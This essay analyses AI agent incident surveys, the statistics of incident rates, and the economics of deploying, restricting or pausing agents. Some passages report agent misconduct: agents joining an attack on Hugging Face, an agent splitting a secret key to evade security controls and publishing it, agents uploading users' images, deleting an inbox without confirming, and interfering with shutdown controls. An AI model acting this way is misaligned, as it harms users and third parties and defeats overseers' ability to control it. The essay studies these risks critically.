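Companies without agents have few agent incidents, so a survey's incident rate depends heavily on how many of them it includes. All the respondents to the Economist Enterprise and Kore.ai surveys already had agents running. EMA's respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were "deploying or evaluating" agentic AI, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. In the NeuralTrust survey, 46 per cent of respondents had not started with agents and another 40 per cent were at the pilot stage. The incident rate across all its respondents was 19.5 per cent, but if none of those who had not started had had an incident, the rate among the rest would be about 36 per cent. NeuralTrust also ran its survey earlier than the others, when fewer agents were in live use.

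The companies that paid for these surveys also sell products to address the problem. Gravitee used its results to launch a product for monitoring and securing agents, ServiceNow promoted its own security software in its announcement, and Rubrik sells tools for undoing agents' mistakes. Token Security, which manages the credentials of software and agents, financed its survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Cloud Security Alliance analysed the answers. These interests do not make the figures false, and NeuralTrust, which also sells protection for agents, published the lowest rate.

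A sponsor's interest is easier to see in how it presents the results. In NeuralTrust's report, 40 per cent of leaders estimated that a major incident would cost between $1 million and $10 million. NeuralTrust's press release, *The State of AI Agent Security* (2025), presents the same 40 per cent figure as an estimate of losses "among affected enterprises". Only about 32 respondents had had an incident, and estimates of what a hypothetical major incident would cost are poor evidence of what those 32 lost.

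Kore.ai claims a margin of error of 3 percentage points, but a random sample of 408 would have a margin of about 4.9 points. It describes the sampled companies as having 2,000 or more employees in its press release, but 1,001 to 5,000 in its report.

DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers newer research from Gravitee, published in November. Gravitee's figure fell from 88 per cent to half within a year. Because agents were spreading during that time, a different question or sample is a likelier explanation than a sudden improvement in safety.

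### Incidents that companies miss

Respondents can report only the incidents they know about, and many know little about their agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 47 per cent of EMA's respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. Just over 46 per cent could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days. Seven organisations said they most often first learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner.

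Companies may also find it hard to establish whether an agent caused an incident. More than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). If an agent works through an employee's account and deletes a file, the log may show only the employee's name, and the company could record the loss as human error. In other cases, it could blame an agent for something an employee did.

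Better monitoring can make a company look worse because it finds more problems. In a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by the communications company Sinch, 74 per cent reported withdrawing a customer-facing agent after deployment. Among organisations with the most mature governance, the share was 81 per cent, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. TechRadar reports Sinch's view that withdrawals are a sign of strong governance rather than weak performance. That is plausible, although well-governed companies may also run more agents and so have more to withdraw. Survey results cannot show whether a company that reports no incidents has safe agents or poor logs.

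### From companies to agents

Even if every answer were accurate, the surveys would not give the chance that a particular agent causes an incident, because they count companies that had incidents, not the incidents themselves. A company with forty incidents counts the same as a company with one. A manufacturer deciding whether to add another agent needs to know how many incidents occur for each agent in use, and how much they cost. Calculating that rate means dividing the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as agent-months (one agent running for one month).

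The number of agents makes a large difference. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of an incident in any month, and that agents fail independently of one another. The chance that a given agent gets through a month without an incident is then 0.999. A company with 100 agents runs 1,200 agent-months in a year, so its chance of at least one incident is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70, or 70 per cent.

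A company with ten agents has an 11 per cent chance of an incident, and one with 1,000 has a chance above 99.99 per cent. The agents are equally reliable in all three companies. A survey of large companies with many agents would find incidents at almost all of them, even if each agent seldom failed.

The same calculation in reverse shows that two surveys could report nearly identical incident rates even if agents failed 25 times as often in one as in the other. Gravitee's respondents had 36.9 agents on average, according to longform.social. A company with that many agents would have an 88 per cent chance of an incident in a year if each agent's monthly chance were about 0.5 per cent. In ServiceNow's worldwide survey, 35 per cent of organisations ran more than 1,000 agents. A company with 1,000 agents would have a 90 per cent chance of an incident in a year if each agent's monthly chance were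 only about 0.02 per cent.

These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because the number of agents varies widely between companies, many agents had not been running for the whole year, and Gravitee's figure includes suspected incidents. Companies may also count agents differently. Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, found an average of 28 agents per respondent, far below ServiceNow's numbers.

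The assumption that agents fail independently is also doubtful. Agents in one company often run on the same model and may share credentials or instructions, so one fault can affect many of them at once. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If incidents cluster like this, a company will have more years without an incident than the formula predicts for the same average rate, but the years with incidents will be worse.

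### Other sources of data

Incident databases are useful for studying what went wrong in individual cases. They are less useful for estimating rates, because they depend on which cases become public and do not record how many agents ran without trouble. Counting entries can also mislead, because an entry may not describe a specific incident. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, summarises a survey in which 32 per cent of organisations had had breaches related to APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. According to the monitor's own explanation, the article does not report a specific incident.

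Insurers' claims records could help more, because an insurer knows how many policies it has sold and how much it has paid out. Claims would still leave out uninsured losses and those too small to claim. Reports from firms that investigate breaches can establish causes, but they cover only cases serious enough to call in an investigator. A study that logged every task of a group of working agents could measure a true failure rate, at least for those agents and tasks.

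The laboratories have already published some incident counts alongside the total number of runs. Anthropic reported six break-ins in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one per 23,500 runs. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI counted a wider range of actions and its agents had open internet access, so the rates are not directly comparable. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that failure rates depend on the agent and its setting, including its tasks and access, and that no single rate applies to agents in general.

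### What a clean record proves

A company can also count its own agent-months and incidents. Many will find that a pilot has had no incidents and may conclude that the agent is safe. They can use the rule of three, a standard statistical shortcut, to check how far such a record supports that conclusion.

If the monthly chance of an incident is *p*, the chance of *n* agent-months without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring, so

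(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to show this.

If a company pilots five agents for ten months without an incident, it has 50 incident-free agent-months, and each agent's monthly incident rate could still be as high as 3/50, or 6 per cent. At that rate, an agent would be more likely than not to cause an incident within a year. To bring that upper limit down to 0.1 per cent, the company would need 3,000 incident-free agent-months, which would take a year with 250 agents, or 250 years for a manufacturer with a single invoice agent.

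A company could learn its agent's error rate sooner by counting invoices instead of months. After 3,000 correct payments, the upper bound on the error rate per payment is 0.1 per cent, and an agent that handles 1,000 invoices a month reaches that number in three months. This is good evidence about misread amounts and mismatched orders, but little evidence about prompt injection if no fraudster sent a doctored invoice during those months.

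The rule also assumes that the company notices every incident. If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles, and 50 months without a noticed incident are consistent with a monthly rate as high as 12 per cent. The rule also requires conditions to stay the same. If the manufacturer moves its agent to a new model, or gives it permission to change suppliers' bank details, it has to restart much of the count.

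## Weighing the gain from deploying against the loss from an incident

Few companies can wait for a record long enough to prove that an agent is safe. Suppose the manufacturer finds that the controls on its agents are weak and will take several months to repair. In the meantime, it can leave the agents running as they are, restrict them or pause them. An expected-value calculation shows when each choice is best, although a company can only estimate most of its inputs.

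### The three choices

Let *b* be the monthly gain from full deployment, compared with having staff do the work. Let *p* be the chance of a serious incident in a month and *L* its cost to the company. Restricted deployment keeps only a share *f* of the gain, but an incident then costs *R*, which is normally less than *L* because the agents have less authority. The expected monthly values are:

- full deployment: *b* − *pL*
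- restricted deployment: *fb* − *pR*
- pause: 0

For simplicity, the calculation uses the same *p* in the first two cases. It leaves out attacks by other organisations' agents because the company faces those whichever option it chooses.

If *b* is $100,000, *p* is 2 per cent, *f* is 0.4 and *R* is $500,000, restriction yields 0.4 × $100,000 − 0.02 × $500,000 = $30,000 a month. The value of full deployment depends on *L*.

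| Cost of an incident (*L*) | Full deployment | Restricted deployment | Pause | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $80,000 | $30,000 | 0 | Full deployment |
| $4 million | $20,000 | $30,000 | 0 | Restricted deployment |
| $6 million | −$20,000 | $30,000 | 0 | Restricted deployment |

If an incident costs $4 million, full deployment still makes money on average, but restricted deployment is better because the company gives up $60,000 of gain to avoid $70,000 of expected loss. The two options are equally good when an incident costs $3.5 million.

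A pause is the best choice only when both full and restricted deployment would lose money. With these figures, *L* must exceed *b*/*p*, or $5 million, and *R* must exceed *fb*/*p*, or $2 million. That happens when restriction cannot cap the loss. For example, an agent may need to read confidential supplier contracts to check invoices, and removing its power to pay would not reduce the loss from a leak of those contracts. If *R* and *L* were both $6 million, full deployment would lose $20,000 a month and restricted deployment would lose $80,000, because the restricted agents would earn less and expose the company to the same loss.

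In practice, restriction would probably make incidents rarer as well as cheaper. If it halved *p* to 1 per cent, a pause would be the best choice only if *R* exceeded $4 million. Holding *p* equal therefore somewhat overstates the case for a pause.

A company that is unsure of *p* can check how much the answer depends on it. Suppose an incident would cost $4 million under full deployment, and the company knows only that the monthly chance of one is between 1 and 6 per cent. Full deployment could then produce anything from a gain of $60,000 a month to a loss of $140,000. Restriction would yield between $10,000 and $35,000 a month, so it is the safer choice if the company cannot narrow the range.

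An average also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A 2 per cent monthly chance of an incident amounts to about 22 per cent over a year. If losing $4 million would bankrupt the manufacturer, it should not treat that risk as equivalent to a bill of $80,000 a month.

### What the agents earn

Companies tend to know more about how their staff use AI than about how much it earns them. In the McKinsey survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80 per cent of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) to it, about the same share as a year earlier. Six per cent both attributed at least 5 per cent of EBIT to AI and called its value significant.

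These answers cover chatbots and other AI tools as well as agents, so they do not give a value for *b*. A company may also save money in one department without anyone tracing the saving to its overall profit. But the gap between 80 and 37 per cent is plausible. If an agent saves a clerk an hour a day, the manufacturer gains only if she does something useful with the hour or it pays for less overtime. Forecasts of savings from a smaller workforce have been too high so far. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent reported that it had.

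Better measurements are available for software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the year of adoption might have been using AI privately.

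With the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, developers made 180 per cent more commits (recorded sets of code changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that users can install). In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value of zero would mean that extra code could not make up for missing review at all. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose for illustration that coding (*x*) and review (*h*) have equal weight in producing finished software:

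output = (½*x*^−3 + ½*h*^−3)^(−1/3)

Coding and review both start at 1, which gives an output of 1. If coding rises to 2.8 and review stays at 1, output rises by only about 24 per cent. Even unlimited coding would raise it by no more than 26 per cent. A company that valued its agents by the amount of code they wrote would therefore set *b* far too high.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which does not need to find customers in an app store. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had told them to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging.

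By April 2026, active developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the order. He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46 times. They compared each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

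The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median size grew from 35 to 61 lines. But nobody measured what the extra code was worth. The company also placed no limits on AI use and had made AI a priority, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

Monthly spending on the main coding agent also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. In the McKinsey survey, one in five respondents said their organisation was limiting its use of AI because of running costs.

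These estimates can change the decision. Suppose a company has 20 developers who each cost $10,000 a month, and an extra pull request is worth as much as an average one. A 46 per cent gain is worth $92,000 a month, or about $75,000 after tool costs of $856 per developer. If *p* is 2 per cent, full deployment is better than a pause as long as an incident costs less than about $3.7 million. With a 14 per cent gain, about $11,000 remains after tool costs, and the limit falls to roughly $540,000.

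### What oversight costs

Restricting an agent often means that people check more of its work, so the share of the gain that the company keeps depends on how long the checking takes. If the invoice agent saves a clerk five minutes per invoice and she spends three minutes checking each payment, the company keeps 0.4 of the gain, as assumed above. If she spends 30 seconds, it keeps 0.9.

But a quick check may not stop a bad payment, and then *R* moves towards *L*. If *L* is $4 million and her quick checks stop nothing, *R* is also $4 million and restriction yields $10,000 a month. That is less than the $30,000 from careful checking and even the $20,000 from full deployment, because she spends time on checks that do nothing.

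This seems to be a real danger in software development. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew about twice as fast as the number of people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated tools took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, that measure does not capture security incidents or defects that nobody has found.

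*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a broader but more mixed picture, based on code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. Among "fleet operators", the group whose work showed the most automation, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

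Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026) surveyed 1,625 IT and security leaders, and 81 per cent said agents needed more time for manual auditing and monitoring than they were supposed to save. An article in SC Media calls this a "net loss of efficiency". Taken literally, the survey result would mean that *b* is negative for most companies once they count oversight, and that they should switch their agents off even if incidents were impossible.

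There are good reasons not to take Rubrik's survey result literally. Rubrik sells monitoring and data recovery products, so it benefits if companies believe that manual oversight is too expensive. Its respondents gave impressions rather than records of hours. They also worked in IT and security, where much of the monitoring takes place, while the time savings often go to other departments. This may be why four-fifths of them reported a loss of time while four-fifths of McKinsey's respondents reported higher productivity. Rubrik Zero Labs itself suspects that business leaders and IT staff see the benefits differently.

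In the same survey, 88 per cent of respondents wanted a way to undo an agent's actions without resetting a whole system, but none said they had one. Developers routinely reverse individual code changes, including those agents make, so a true figure of zero among 1,625 organisations is hard to believe, which suggests caution about the survey's wording. The survey is reasonable evidence that security teams find agents burdensome, but it cannot supply a figure for the calculation. A company would do better to record the hours its own staff spend on checking and subtract their cost from *b*.

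### What an incident costs

The harm from an incident goes beyond the money or data an agent loses. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, lists the consequences of the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI. OpenAI reported significant engineering costs and research delays, and moved staff to security and safety work. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI.

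Part of that cost came from OpenAI's own decision to hold back work after the incident. An ordinary company could face a similar cost on a smaller scale. If the manufacturer would halt its agents for three months after a serious incident, it should add the gain lost in that time, $300,000 in the example, to *L*.

Executives also worry about effects outside the IT department. According to a press release carried by AAP, survey respondents named fines, supply-chain disruption, lost revenue and damage to reputation as the main dangers. The survey appears to be the Economist Enterprise one that Rubrik supported. The list is a useful checklist, but it includes no estimate of what each danger would cost.

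### How much to spend on controls

Once a company decides to keep agents running, it must decide how much to spend on making them safer. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a widely used model for such decisions. In their model, a company's expected loss is the chance of a breach multiplied by its cost. Spending on security lowers the chance, but each further dollar lowers it by less. The company should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

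Suppose that spending *z* dollars a month lowers the chance of an incident from *p* to *S*(*z*). The net benefit is

(*p* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*,

and it is greatest where −*S*′(*z*) × *L* = 1. Here *S*′(*z*) is the change in the chance of an incident for each extra dollar.

One curve that fits the model is *S*(*z*) = *p*/(1 + *z*/*k*), where *k* is the monthly spending that halves the chance of an incident. If *L* is $4 million and *p* is 2 per cent, the expected loss with no spending is $80,000 a month. If *k* is $20,000, the best amount to spend is also $20,000. This lowers the expected loss to $40,000, so spending and expected loss together come to $60,000. Spending $40,000 would lower the expected loss to about $26,700 but raise the total to $66,700.

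In this example the firm spends 25 per cent of its original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of curves the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the original expected loss. They also found that a firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it may cost too much.

Something similar may apply to an agent that reads emails from strangers and is easy to mislead. More filters might help little, and the manufacturer might gain more by removing the agent's ability to make payments. The model cannot represent that choice, because it assumes that spending changes only the probability of a breach, not its cost.

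The 37 per cent limit does not hold in every case. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a curve relating risk to spending that meets all of the model's original conditions and makes it worthwhile to spend up to half of the expected loss. After slightly relaxing one condition, he found cases in which the best amount to spend is close to the whole expected loss. His curves describe threats that a firm can remove almost completely for a fixed sum. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that mathematicians have extended the 37 per cent result to many other curves. Both findings can be correct because the limit depends on how risk falls as spending rises. Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume the original curves match any real threat.

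A pause does not fit the rule either. It costs the company *b* and removes the whole expected loss from its own agents at once, so it is worthwhile whenever *b* is less than *pL*. In the example with a $6 million loss, if the company could not restrict its agents, it would be right to give up $100,000 a month to avoid an expected loss of $120,000. That is 83 per cent of the expected loss, far above the supposed limit.

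Gordon and Loeb acknowledged the model's other limits. It covers a single period and a single threat. It also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning the firm cares only about average results, so they excluded catastrophic losses.

### Losses that fall on others

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the loss is what a breach costs the firm itself, as *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) makes explicit. *L* in the calculation above also covers only the firm's own loss. But an agent can cause what economists call an externality, which here means harm to others who receive none of its benefits, as happened to Hugging Face and the organisations breached by Claude.

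Suppose an incident costs the manufacturer $1 million and its suppliers another $5 million, because fraudsters use the suppliers' stolen bank details. Full deployment is worth $80,000 a month to the manufacturer but produces a combined loss of $20,000 a month for the manufacturer and its suppliers. If the manufacturer considers only its own accounts, it will still choose full deployment and will spend too little on controls. Liability rules can correct this by making the company pay for the harm, but only if the victims can identify the source and the company can afford to pay.

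The calculation also treats each company separately, although many of them run agents on the same few models. If 1,000 companies each have a 2 per cent chance of an incident in a given month, and the incidents are independent, about 20 companies will have one in a typical month. If the incidents all come from one fault in a shared model, there will be none in 98 per cent of months and 1,000 at once in the rest. The monthly average is 20 in both cases, but 1,000 simultaneous incidents would be much harder to deal with, because companies would compete for the same specialists to repair their systems and some of their suppliers and customers would be affected at the same time.

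A single company has little reason to prepare for this on behalf of the others. It may even worry less about a fault that would also hit its competitors, since it would not fall behind them. A company can reduce its own exposure by using different models for different tasks, but this gives it more systems to test and monitor, and the wider risk still depends on what all the companies do together.

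### The value of waiting and of learning

The monthly calculation treats each month alone, although what a company does now can limit what it can do later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the development of natural land that may be impossible to restore in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that if better information is coming, keeping the land intact has a value that the ordinary comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a related argument for business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can postpone an irreversible investment holds an option, which it gives up by investing.

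Suppose that *L* is $4 million and the manufacturer does not know whether its monthly chance of an incident is 0.5 or 3.5 per cent. It considers both equally likely, and a security review will settle the question in a month. Full deployment is worth $80,000 a month if the chance is low and loses $40,000 if it is high, so the average is $20,000. Leaving restriction aside, the manufacturer could do one of three things over the next year:

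- It could deploy now and dismiss the clerks, which would commit it for the whole year. The expected gain is 12 × $20,000 = $240,000.
- It could wait for the review and deploy only if the chance is low. The expected gain is ½ × 11 × $80,000 = $440,000.
- It could deploy now, keep the clerks available at no extra cost, and stop if the review finds a high chance. The expected gain is $20,000 + $440,000 = $460,000.

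Waiting is much better than an irreversible commitment, even though the commitment has a positive expected value. But if the company can stop easily, deploying now is slightly better than waiting. An incident during the first month could change that, because some harm is permanent. If an agent publishes suppliers' bank details, the review cannot make them secret again. If permanent harm raises the cost of an incident above $5 million, deploying for the first month loses money on average and the company should wait.

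Deployment may be hardest to reverse in the organisations that gain most from it. In the McKinsey survey, nearly three-quarters of the respondents who reported the largest gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with one-quarter of the others. Only 92 respondents were in the first group, and the survey cannot show that redesign caused their gains. But a company that has rebuilt its accounts department around agents will find it harder to return to clerks than one that has added an agent to its existing process.

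Waiting helps only if the company learns something in the meantime. Security researchers may publish a new weakness, or a developer may explain what went wrong in an incident elsewhere. The company's own engineers can test the agents in a sandbox. OpenAI's two-day halt in July 2026 showed that time alone is not enough.

A company can learn some things about an agent only by using it. During a pause, it adds nothing to its record of incident-free months, and its staff get no practice working with the agent. He et al. estimated that developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after adopting AI, and nearly twice as many after nine months. They could not show that practice caused all of that growth, since the models also improved and heavier users may have been more productive anyway. If practice did matter, a three-month pause at the start would also postpone the larger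 gains that come later.

With a restricted deployment, the company still learns some of this at a lower risk. But while a clerk releases every payment, the company learns little about how well it would catch a fraudulent payment without her.

### How boards and security chiefs decide

Many companies seem to decide to adopt agents first and deal with the risk afterwards. Rubrik Zero Labs says pressure from boards and business leaders often drives adoption. Of the security and IT leaders it surveyed, 86 per cent expected agents to outpace their company's safeguards within a year. In the survey described by AAP, 88 per cent of business decision-makers thought agents brought new types of risk that existing controls could not manage, although all of them already had agents in live use.

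Kavitha Mariappan, Rubrik's chief transformation officer, told SC Media that the burden of oversight was shifting to the teams that maintain operations. SC Media links this shift to competition that rewards speed. Her account fits the company that He and colleagues studied, where the target for merged pull requests reflected the faster output but not the heavier load on reviewers. He and colleagues also cite Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Managers with a target for merged pull requests have a strong reason to count *b* and little reason to look for *p*.

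Security chiefs have a personal incentive to favour caution. In the Rubrik survey, 92 per cent said they would fear for their jobs after a breach driven by an agent. A security chief who could lose her job over an incident but gets no credit for the savings could favour a pause even when restricting agents would be better for the company. A business leader who gets that credit could favour full deployment for equally personal reasons.

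These surveys record pressures and fears, but not how boards actually decide or how often companies compare the options in financial terms before choosing. In McKinsey's survey, high performers were twice as likely as other respondents to have a defined process for measuring what AI contributes, so many companies would probably struggle to make that comparison. A company without such a process can still estimate the largest loss it could bear and check whether its agents have enough authority to cause it.

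## The arguments for and against a pause

Since the Hugging Face incident, critics of AI, security companies and public officials have argued over whether companies should keep using agents. Few of them want companies to stop altogether. They mostly disagree about how much authority an agent should have and which checks it should pass first.

### Who has called for a halt

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, made the clearest call for a pause. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) wrote that nobody could trust the current agents, and that the US government should recall them until developers fix them, like cars with defective brakes. The recall would cover open-ended agents with internet access, so the manufacturer's invoice agent, which has one task and cannot reach the open internet, would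 probably stay in use.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a conditional halt, in which organisations would give agents no system access until they pass a stand-down drill. In the drill, staff order the agents to stop, then check that they have lost their access and are doing nothing. Calvin Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, objects to the design itself, an objection that a temporary halt would not answer. Das and Aryan quote him as calling it a "really bad idea" to let software carry out a language model's plans autonomously, because the model's output is unpredictable.

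Several opponents of a halt spoke to ITWeb. Ian van Rensburg of the security company Check Point said the business value was real, so adoption was not slowing. Anna Collard of KnowBe4 Africa, which sells security training, knew of nobody cancelling an agent programme. Warren Olivier of the data company Cloudera said nobody should walk away from open AI infrastructure. But he also wanted companies to put controls in place before giving agents autonomy, and to decide in advance which agents to switch off first.

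Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also supports adopting AI agents if it is done securely, according to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*.

Olivier would put controls in place before giving agents autonomy, which is close to the condition that Homeland Security News Wire proposes. The two sides disagree mainly about agents that already run with weak controls. Supporters of a halt would switch these agents off while fixing the controls, whereas most opponents would keep them running.

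### Behaviour that tests did not reveal

Marcus argues that a company can use an agent safely only if it knows how the agent will behave, and that recent incidents surprised even the developers. He concludes that companies should not be using such agents yet.

There is good evidence for the second premise. About 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated although OpenAI had meant them to work separately, and Homeland Security News Wire notes that tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. Surprises also happen outside laboratories. Willison (2026) quotes a user who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete an inbox. The user could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Another OpenAI agent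 split a secret access key into pieces to evade security controls and published it on GitHub.

The first premise is weaker, because a company can also use an unpredictable agent safely if the agent's permissions leave it little power to do harm. The manufacturer, for example, can use an agent that cannot make payments. This argument fails if agents often get past their limits, as OpenAI's did. Settling the question would require measuring how often agents in ordinary work get past properly enforced limits.

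Opponents of a halt answer that the incidents came from tests unlike business use. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, accepts that the cases may not apply broadly to businesses that do not test frontier models for cyber attacks. No bank has suffered such an incident, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). But the executives Alspach interviewed concluded that businesses cannot assume a provider's built-in safeguards will be enough. The test cases do not show how often agents fail in ordinary work, so they are a poor basis for either recalling agents generally or assuming they are safe.

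Developers could supply some of the missing evidence, but they have a stake in the result. Johan Steyn, founder of the consultancy AIforBusiness.net, told ITWeb that in these cases the laboratory was investigator, judge and defendant at once. He advises companies to demand independent test results and the right to audit.

### Whether companies can stop their agents

A company should not run something dangerous that it cannot stop, and many companies appear unable to stop their agents quickly. This is a stronger argument for a pause because each company can check whether it applies. IT-Online's *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of 298 infrastructure leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom. Only 15 per cent had automatic circuit breakers, which halt an agent that makes runaway errors or gets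 stuck in a loop. Although 57 per cent called their governance weak, 70 per cent believed their agents operated within safe boundaries, so at least 27 per cent held both views.

Two other surveys show a similar mismatch, though both come from companies that gain if customers feel unprepared. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports that nine in ten IT leaders told the monitoring company WanAware they could find rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the effects within minutes. In a study by HackerOne, which sells security testing, 94 per cent of enterprises had expanded their use of AI over the past year, while 66 per cent tested it regularly, as its product chief reports in TechRadar's *Why agentic AI is no longer a free magic tool*.

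A company without an automatic breaker may still be able to stop an agent by hand. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much harm the agent can do first. If a faulty invoice agent sends a wrong payment of $2,000 every minute, and staff need half an hour to notice and revoke its credentials, the company could lose $60,000. A breaker that trips after three unusual payments would cap the loss at $6,000. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's live storage in seconds, so no manual procedure would have helped.

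A stand-down drill would show how long it takes to stop an agent. If an agent fails the drill and could do unbearable harm before it can be stopped, the company has a good reason to pause it and knows what would end the pause. The argument that companies should wait for better standards is weaker. In the Gartner survey, 55 per cent of leaders called their existing IT risk tools completely outdated, but nobody can say when better ones will be good enough. A company can also remove unneeded permissions without any new standard.

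### Acting while losses are small

Some warnings about agents are based on timing. If most losses have been small so far and companies are becoming more dependent on agents, a halt will never be easier than it is now. Nathan Hill of Gartner makes part of this argument in IT-Online, where he says that growing dependence leaves IT leaders less flexibility to switch agents off. He advises companies to identify the agents that must keep running, but does not call for a pause.

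Gartner predicts that without strong governance, 40 per cent of infrastructure organisations scaling AI will suffer a disruption to a critical service by 2028. TechRadar's *Lack of AI governance could force 40% of enterprises to roll back* reports a separate Gartner forecast that two in five enterprises will cut back or retire autonomous agents by 2027. If the forecasts are right, many companies will face an expensive reversal. But Gartner sells advice on governance, and its predictions give little indication of how large the losses would be.

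Past incidents are also a poor guide to how often agents cause harm. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 since 2022, according to Mawson, including deletions, intrusions and interference with shutdown controls. The number may be small because agents seldom cause harm or because companies seldom disclose it.

Even if dependence is growing, a company can prepare for a later halt without halting now. The manufacturer could keep two clerks practised in the manual process and maintain an up-to-date description of it. This keeps some of the option value of waiting and costs much less than giving up the agent. The company can test how dependent it is by switching the agent off for a day. A halt is less urgent if the department copes, but if it cannot, the company may already have missed the time when halting would have been inexpensive.

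### Doing without the most capable models

Arun Ramchandran of QBurst advises most enterprises to use cheaper, less capable models for now. He also told Das and Aryan that capability conflicts with alignment because of the way developers train models with rewards, which would make the strongest models riskier. OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles fits that view. Krish Ramineni, chief executive of Fireflies.ai, says companies could build successful businesses on today's models even if they did not improve for more than five years. Both men run companies that benefit if customers buy now instead of waiting for something better.

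However, the conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that a newer model is not always the riskier choice. A company can compare two models on its own tasks, counting attempts to exceed permissions as well as ordinary mistakes.

Even if Ramchandran is right, his argument supports only a delay in adopting the newest models. Some banks may already be delaying. Business Standard reports that one source told Reuters the Hugging Face incident had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models.

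### Shadow AI

Opponents of a halt often predict that staff will keep using agents without permission because they find them useful. In their view, a halt would increase the risk because a company cannot watch tools it does not know about. Shiva Varma, an analyst at Gartner, makes a version of this argument in ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*, warning that too many restrictions on simple agents slow delivery and drive "shadow development". This is an analyst's judgement, and the best available test of it is what happened when companies banned chatbots in 2023.

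Samsung's chip division allowed staff to use ChatGPT in spring 2023, and engineers pasted confidential source code into it, so approval alone had not protected the company's data. In May Samsung banned generative AI tools on its devices and internal networks until it could provide a secure way to use them, and in November it presented its own model, Gauss. JPMorgan Chase also restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and later gave its staff an internal alternative, so the ban worked more like a pause in both companies.

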